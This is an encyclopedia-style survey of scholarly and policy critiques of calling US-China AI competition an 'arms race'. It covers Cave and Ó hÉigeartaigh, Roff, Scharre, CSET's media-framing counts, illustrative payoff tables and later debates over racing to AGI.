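# Scholarly critiques of the "AI arms race" metaphor: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Roff, and Scharre

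## How AI came to be called an arms race

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition among states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use artificial intelligence. Officials, journalists and AI researchers have used the phrase since the mid-2010s, some to demand more spending and others a ban. Between 2018 and 2021, Stephen Cave, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Heather Roff and Paul Scharre published three short texts arguing that the name is wrong, that using it is dangerous, or both.

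### The older meaning

In security studies, an arms race occurs when two or more rival states build up their military forces abnormally fast in response to each other. This definition excludes a state that replaces its old tanks on the usual schedule, as well as one that arms quickly for reasons of domestic politics. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives as the two standard cases the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Rivals in such a race spend a growing share of national wealth on weapons, often with little or no gain over each other. Some scholars add a numerical threshold for "abnormally fast", and Scharre's own test relies on it.

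Battleships and missiles are weapons that an outsider can count. The term "arms race" is harder to apply to AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it is used across the whole economy and is not a weapon in itself. A hospital, a bank and an air force may all use the same methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, for this reason, scholars of AI governance tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race.

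The more ambitious versions of the race story involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. Someone who expects the first country with AGI to gain such an advantage will think second place is worth very little, and will naturally talk about winning and losing.

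### From the 2015 letter to the headlines of 2018

An early and prominent use of the phrase came from people who wanted to prevent such a race. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, had helped to organise it. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The signatories wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) that the key question for humanity was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting".

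The signatories expected that once one major power pushed ahead, every significant military would mass-produce autonomous weapons, because these do not require the expensive, hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons do. They also expected terrorists and dictators to soon buy them on the black market. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This use of "arms race" is fairly close to the one in security studies, because the signatories had in mind a class of weapons and states arming in response to one another. They also thought the race could still be prevented.

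In March 2016 a Google system beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, in front of more than 280 million mostly Chinese viewers. The match spurred China's interest in AI, and Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee on the "artificial intelligence fever" that followed. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

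The document reads mostly as an industrial plan from a country trying to catch up and then lead. The Council gave far more space to manufacturing, medicine, city management, an ageing population and slower economic growth than to defence, and it admitted that China still lagged behind developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips. But it also wanted AI to strengthen national defence and civilian and military researchers to share their results, so foreign readers looking for a military programme could find one.

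Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark that nearly every later account quotes. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that the occasion was a "science lesson" for the start of the school year and that some outlets had sensationalized the sentence as a Russian plan to take over the world. Putin had also said something close to the opposite. The Associated Press (2017), in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler*, reported that he warned a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations, though he also predicted wars between drones. Most retellings left out the promise. The political scientist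 Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

Headlines about an AI arms race had started before Putin spoke. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, opens with three of them. Wired ran "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" on 8 August 2017, less than three weeks after the Chinese plan. The Wall Street Journal followed in March 2018 with "The New Arms Race in AI", and Bloomberg in November with "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race". In three years, the supposed race had widened from one class of weapon to AI in general.

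Officials who wanted more military AI also adopted the phrase "arms race", which critics had used to argue for less. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called for more American investment and said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre cites both men alongside the 2015 letter to show that critics and proponents used the same phrase. Critics were still using it in March 2018, when leading AI researchers called for a boycott of a Korean university, accusing it and a defence firm of helping to "accelerate the arms race" in autonomous weapons.

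Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the Chinese plan, reported the Korean boycott in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), where she also made an early case against the phrase. She argued that AI is not a weapon or even a single technology, and that American and Chinese researchers cooperate a great deal. In *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than a battleship, but concluded that the world should expect many AI arms races instead of one. Accepting that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore does not settle whether the phrase fits, which also depends on how much of AI the word "arms" may cover.

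### What CSET counted

For *Mainframes*, CSET's researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI, published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for what they called the competition frame, meaning any passage that presents work on AI as a race, whether between states, firms or anyone else. Phrases that counted included "arms race", "Cold War", "Sputnik moment", "supremacy in Europe", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry". They then sorted the uses by whether the writer or speaker invoked competition to motivate a change of course, to explain the state of the world, or to criticise the frame itself.

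The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The Chinese plan and Putin's remark came two years later, so neither can have introduced the idea to these outlets. Most uses were explanatory, though uses that motivated action or offered critique increased over time, and both were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the United States, members of the French and Russian governments most often used it this way.

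*RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), a companion paper, gives some of the raw counts. Ghosh and Loustaunau built software for CSET to find the frame automatically, and they published the results of the human coding they used to train it. Their figures for the three outlets add up to 4,088 articles about AI, which fits CSET's "more than 4,000".

| Outlet | Articles mentioning AI | Articles with the competition frame | Share |
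|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| Foreign Affairs | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |

Most of the sample comes from Reuters, and only one Foreign Affairs article uses the arms race frame. The 293 articles that use the frame average fewer than 37 a year, so the 2015 peak may be based on few texts. Two coders working independently agreed on 97 percent of the articles they both read. Because the frame is rare, much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each coder had marked one article in fourteen at random, they would have agreed about 87 percent of the time.

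A larger problem for anyone interested in the phrase "arms race" is that the frame covers many other kinds of competition. Ghosh and Loustaunau's printed examples include a passage about Detroit carmakers competing for engineers and another about Amazon, Microsoft and IBM fighting over video services, neither of which has anything to do with armies. The *Mainframes* sample also contains neither Chinese-language press nor any of the three outlets whose headlines open the study.

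In *Contending Frames* (2021), the same team, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, searched a much larger collection of 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used a cruder method this time, looking for words such as "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The share of articles with the competition frame again peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled out. Competition was the most common of the four frames they compared, ahead of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush, yet it appeared in only 1.3 percent of AI articles in 2020. More than 95 percent of articles used none of the four. Press releases lower these percentages, since one distributor, PR Newswire, supplied 28 percent of the AI articles, and the collection lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. Imbrie and colleagues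 advise caution in generalising from it. Still, both studies suggest that race talk was a small part of what people read about AI. It may have had more influence than its share implies, because senators and defence officials were among those using it to call for action.

### Three texts, three claims

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), is the earliest of the critiques and examines the effects that talk of a race can have. They wrote it in November 2017, within months of the Chinese plan and Putin's remark. Both ran research centres at the University of Cambridge, Cave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Ó hÉigeartaigh the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). Their paper shared the top prize at a new conference on AI, ethics and society.

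Roff, then also a researcher at Cambridge, published "The Frame Problem: The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. The Bulletin's editor had asked four experts for their views on global AI competition. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, Mecklin (2019) summarises Roff's view that the arms race description is inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

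Scharre was vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and had written *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. His article appeared in the Texas National Security Review in June 2021. He concluded that military AI did not meet the security studies definition of an arms race, and spent most of the article on the dangers he still saw.

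These texts combine three claims in different proportions, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Readers can easily mistake the texts for three versions of one argument.

One criticism of the "arms race" label is that it is false. To test this, one compares what states are doing with a definition of an arms race. The answer may change when spending changes, and it may differ between AI as a whole and its military part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that the scholars who reject the label for the whole competition agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

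Another claim is that using the phrase does harm. The relevant evidence is about people who decided differently because they believed in a race, such as the American politicians who, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents, invoke one to argue against regulation. The claim concerns race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that one country or company must win, whether or not competitors are actually speeding up their work to get ahead of one another. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the risks of the framing and the risks of an actual race separately. Even an accurate report of an arms race could make the race worse, just as an accurate report that a bank is weak can start a run on it. If the claim is right, it applies to the signatories of 2015 as much as to the Pentagon, whatever their intentions.

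Scharre also argues that the competition is dangerous whatever anyone calls it, and he sees no contradiction between this and his claim that "arms race" is a false description. If an army fields an untested system because it fears that a rival will do so first, the system may fail in the same way whether newspapers called the competition an arms race or healthy rivalry. Two years earlier, in *Killer Apps: The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019), he had argued that the real danger for each country was a belief in the race that would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind.

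## Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018 on the dangers of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five-page paper covers more than the phrase "arms race". It discusses the rhetoric of a "race for strategic advantage", which they had noticed in military discussions of AI and well outside them. They accepted that this rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had just announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But they worried about the effect the rhetoric might have.

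Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw dangers in both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Some harm can come from the narrative alone. For example, fear of helping China could lead legislators to reject a safety law even if China is not racing.

Later work has added detail on the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind seemed worse. Regulators can sometimes stop a race to the bottom on safety within one country, but no regulator has authority over both states. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental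 support to the fear about corner-cutting, since falling behind was what led to unsafe choices in its idealised race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what AI researchers could do about these risks, and briefly looked for ways to encourage collaboration and responsible progress by describing the rush towards powerful AI differently. Researchers were an obvious audience, since the signatories of the 2015 letter had helped to spread the phrase "AI arms race". But the advice can work only if the way people talk affects what governments and companies decide, and a government that believes its rival is racing will not relax because scientists choose gentler words.

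### How talk could start a race

Suppose two rivals must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and do not come from the 2018 paper. They show what one side gets, and the other side faces the same table.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let p be one side's estimate of the probability that the rival will hold back. The expected payoff is 4p for holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, for racing. Holding back is better only if 4p > 2p + 1, which requires p to be greater than one half.

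A government that puts p at 0.6 expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing, so it holds back. If speeches and headlines persuade it that p is only 0.4, the figures become 1.6 and 1.8, and it races, even though neither the technology nor the rival's intentions have changed. The rival sees the crash programme, lowers its own estimate and races too. Each side then ends up with 1 instead of 4, and those who predicted a race appear to have been right.

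Talk can also change what a government thinks it would gain by winning. If the payoff for racing alone is T instead of 3, holding back is the better choice only when p > 1/(5 − T). At T = 3.5 the required confidence rises to two thirds, and at T = 4 holding back is not the better choice even if the government is certain its rival will hold back. At T = 5, racing has an expected payoff of 4p + 1, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Telling a government that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest in effect raises its estimate of T, whether or not the claim is true.

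The warning about race talk therefore depends on the actual payoffs. If racing alone really is worth 5, both sides will race however people describe AI development.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is closer to the first table. They accept the racers' premise that the first state to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. But they argue that this premise makes winning worth much less than it seems. A rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the work is finished. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. And the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

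Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but will race if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the other side will also hold back is above one ninth. Race talk would therefore change a government's choice only if it lowered the government's estimate of that probability below one ninth.

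In another, much less comforting example from the same paper, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, which means p would have to be above nine tenths. Neither set of numbers is a measurement, and the gap between one ninth and nine tenths is a fair indication of how uncertain this reasoning is.

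The same model gives some support to seeking a better framing, because anything that lowers p can in principle be reversed. Katzke and Futerman consider a public promise to cooperate a relatively weak commitment, since a state that breaks it loses only credibility, and they put more hope in verifying what the other side is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state's own actions influence how likely its adversary is to race, which the simple table leaves out. A government that treats p as fixed will therefore underestimate the disadvantages of racing.

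### Race talk as an argument for policy

In July 2025 race framing became the official language of American AI policy. *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), published by Phenomenal World, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan's first line, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, states that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state laws on AI, speed up infrastructure construction and buy more AI for the government, especially for the military.

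AI companies had asked for much of this in similar terms. In a March 2025 submission on the plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brings it into every policy proposal. One proposal was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, which would also have saved OpenAI money and helped it avoid lawsuits.

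Politicians also used the argument to oppose regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The ban did not become law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Oversight of AI hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries and linked unrestricted development to American values, a link that several senators then adopted.

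In "When the Chips are Down" (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced how technology companies had used the story of a race with China since 2017. They compared what executives said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with the policies they wanted. One of the four retold much of the paper for Transformer, an online publication about AI. According to this account, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz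 paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website included the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The dispute over chips may be the most revealing part of this history. The Biden administration wanted to win the race by keeping advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, as the Trump White House's AI czar, wanted to win it by having the world run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed. If people can use the race to justify both a policy and its opposite, race talk is little help in predicting which policy a government will choose.

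Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and he sees it as dangerous partly because it could fulfil itself. This goes further than the 2018 paper, in which he and Cave accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes. The two positions are compatible if the rivalry over researchers, chips and markets is real but the decisive advantage at the end of it is a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes roughly the same distinction. The passage describes the US-China race for global dominance as largely a fiction that is promoted almost only in the West, and adds that the AGI race that does exist is among mostly American companies.

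Transformer's article should not count as independent confirmation of "When the Chips are Down", because its author co-wrote the paper with Hashim, who edits Transformer. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the author's residency. Coefficient Giving has funded work at CSET and the RAND Corporation too, which the article lists among the shapers of Biden's China policy. It is hard to say whether this connection biases the article, or in which direction.

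All this is good evidence that companies and politicians use race framing to win policies, but much weaker evidence that the framing caused the competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have had commercial reasons to compete regardless of what anyone said about China, and lobbyists who could not mention China would have used another argument, such as jobs.

There are a few hints that the framing changed decisions. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that senior Biden officials privately described every move as calculated to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". That shows a belief guiding decisions, though the officials could as easily have formed it from intelligence reports as from slogans. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line made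 things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk in one country would weaken the case for restraint in the other in this way, but this example rests on a single remark, reported at second hand.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe a slower way for talk to lead to a race. They compared how the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025. They argue that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. For example, American export controls led Nvidia to make the H800, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. American officials took DeepSeek's success with the chip as a reason for more controls. Xinhua, China's state news agency,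 took that success as proof that controls had failed and celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead. Its celebration also suggests that race talk is not confined to the West.

### The case for talking about a race

Defenders of race talk can fairly reply that the United States and China are rivals, that AI matters to their rivalry, and that a politician who says so is reporting a fact. Alarm also prompts action. Sacks has called it an open secret in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. She meant this as a criticism, but someone who thinks Congress is too slow might see it as an advantage.

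Export controls on chips are the usual example of a useful result. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended them by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who had complained that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) supports part of this claim. The controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, but Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models, better software and chips that the rules still allowed.

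It is doubtful that race framing deserves much credit for this. One can argue for keeping advanced chips from a rival's army without claiming that anyone is about to win a race. The framing has not protected the controls either. In the summer of 2025, the administration that had promised to win the race decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which annoyed many national security experts. A measure that slows a rival may also convince it that it has to race. Liu and Widder quote a Xinhua article that described the restrictions as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and argued that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate on their own. In terms of the payoff table, export controls make racing harder for China but may also make China less willing to hold back, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

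McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that the critics, in their concern with safety and international stability, have paid too little attention to the anti-Chinese racial fear in the idea of an AI arms race.

### Proposals to slow down together

Eight years after the 2018 paper, researchers are still looking for a better framing, some of them at the same university. In June 2026 Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published an anthology against the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition, with essays by diplomats, economists and security experts. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors warn that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar argument. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment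 have tried a different approach. When officials in Washington ask them who is winning the race, they answer that AI is winning and that neither country is ready for it.

Governments have moved a little toward cooperation. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to promote AI governance. The Irish Times reported the news under the headline *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026), which presents a body for cooperation as a move in the race, though it may well be both. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, and before they met again in Shenzhen in November, observers expected them to continue a dialogue on AI.

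The boldest attempts at cooperation have come from the companies. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down together in favour of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

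Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them. The plaintiffs argue that it is illegal for chief rivals to agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them, because customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

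In the first payoff table, a competitor does worst by holding back alone, and the July statement suggests that laboratory employees see their own position similarly. It would help them to be confident that the others will hold back too. The most direct way to get that confidence is an agreement, which the plaintiffs say antitrust law forbids. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the American government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. None of this depends on how anyone talks about China. The laboratories can watch each other's releases, and softer language would not remove the commercial pressure or the legal risk.

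OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up. The proposal differs greatly from the company's submission of March 2025, but the older view has not disappeared. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and write that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems" for their security. If only American laboratories accepted limits, other countries would still have as large a stake in developing those systems.

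## Roff in 2019 on why the competition is not an arms race

Roff argued in the May/June 2019 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the competition was not an arms race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, had accepted that talk of a race reflected something real.

Roff starts with the term "AI", which has no settled definition. Because AI is usually one component of a larger system, Roff proposes the term "AI +", followed by whatever the AI is part of. For example, an armed drone that recognises vehicles is AI plus an airframe, a camera and a missile. A hospital scanner that recognises tumours may use similar software, but it is AI plus a scanner. On this view, nobody can say which country is ahead in AI without specifying the larger system, and the leader may differ from one system to another.

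Roff writes that countries are competing in AI research, adoption and deployment "in all sectors of multiple economies and in warfare". Most of this competition is outside warfare, and Roff concludes, in the passage that Mecklin quotes, that it "is not really an arms race". Roff warns that governments that see all of it in military terms may adopt policies or regulations that escalate rivalry and "increase the likelihood of actual conflict".

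Roff's warning could hold even if the label were accurate. "AI +" also leaves open the possibility of an arms race in a particular combination, and makes that question easier to ask, because states can count drones in a way that they cannot count AI. Scharre opened his case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* with Roff's remark that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", then examined the military part of that competition separately.

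Chris Demchak, a cyberspace scholar at the US Naval War College, agreed in the same issue of the Bulletin that AI does not herald a new arms race, but was much more pessimistic. Demchak treats AI as a subset of "cyber" that is accelerating an older competition between the United States and a rising, authoritarian China. Demchak argues that people who worry about an arms race should worry more about the "profound disruption to the existing global order" if China prevails. No single democracy has the scale and resources to match China, Demchak says in a passage quoted in Democracy Digest's *Democracies failing to counter China’s push to dominate cyberspace and AI*, so democracies need a collective approach.

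Roff and Demchak both reject the "arms race" label because the competition is wider than weapons. Roff takes this as a reason to avoid military thinking, while Demchak takes it to mean that much more than military strength is at stake. Agreeing that the competition is not an arms race therefore does not settle how hard a country should compete.

### The missing finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, criticize the word "race" rather than the word "arms". A race implies a finish line, and AI development has none. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had a clear end when someone planted a flag on the Moon. A country that gains a lead in military AI will keep it only until others catch up. To win for good, it would have to use that lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research,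 or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. Arbel and Tokson think officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

They also argue that a leader who speeds up can make its rivals faster too. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

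Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. They mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because of factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. Arbel and Tokson consider AI different, but the lithography exception may matter more than they allow, because developers train the best AI models on chips made with that technique.

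The lack of a finish line is also a stronger objection to calling the competition a race than to calling it an "arms race" in the older sense. Britain and Germany were in an arms race when they built battleships against each other, even though it had no finish line. One can accept Roff's objection to "arms" and reject the objection to "race", or the other way round.

Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) object to both words in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, the Cambridge anthology that appeared six weeks later. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind it and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that countries will compete over AI. But in a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Harding writes that since nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Harding would rather compare AI to the space race,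 as an example of diplomacy turning a rivalry into a framework of rules. The White House used the same comparison to call for victory, which suggests that changing the metaphor will not achieve much by itself.

Not all the contributors argue for calm. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes states that become locked in competitions as much by domestic pressure as by real need. That would also count against the security studies label, which requires states to arm in response to each other.

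In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle restates the argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and telecommunications. She suggests that the arms race metaphor persists because people project a contest between companies onto countries. The leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese, are fighting over market share in something close to a zero-sum game, but one country's growth does not have to come at another's expense.

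Coyle considers the metaphor harmful for countries other than the United States and China, because it makes AI policy look like a choice of sides. About two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and no country makes all the equipment that AI needs. A middle power is better off finding out where it depends on others and where others depend on it. Vietnam, for instance, backs a domestic champion and research on its own language models while keeping international partners.

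Coyle also calls predictions of superintelligence next year "fanciful". The general-purpose argument depends on a similar judgement about timing. Electricity took decades to make factories measurably more productive, which gave other countries plenty of time to adopt it, but AI might not give them that long.

### If there is a single prize

If AGI is only a few years away and the first country to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, the competition has a single prize and a finish line. The fact that AI is many tools in many industries is then no longer a good argument against calling it an arms race. A system that can do most intellectual work could be the "AI" in every "AI +", including AI plus weapons design. Roff and Coyle take the breadth of AI as a reason to drop the military language, but on this view that breadth makes the prize so large.

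Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that reportedly influenced Washington policy circles. He expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and thinks "the free world's very survival" depends on who develops it first. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

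Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*, but first reconstruct it carefully. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who has that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Its defenders can also say that safety research needs powerful models to study, so slowing down would delay that research too. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety when the dangerous moment comes, while a country level with its rival cannot. Someone who believes all this can take the dangers of AI very seriously and still want to race.

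The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND that differ on whether a fast race is dangerous. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend, and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Once AGI arrives, it might help governments to predict events and misunderstand each other less.

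Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress, and a fast but secret race would leave them more ignorant of each other than a slow one. The editors of the collection also ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, regards speed as the danger, because companies are already cutting corners on safety and the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's. If the first AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, the side that is behind may have the most reason to attack when everyone can see who is ahead.

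### Is the prize worth racing for?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the racers with payoffs like those used above for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. They start with the numbers they think a racer has in mind, then change two of them.

| | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the racers see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
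| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change accounts for risks that grow when both sides hurry, such as nuclear instability, preventive war and loss of control over AI. The second accounts for doubts about whether the winner could dominate anyone. They write that with both changes, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

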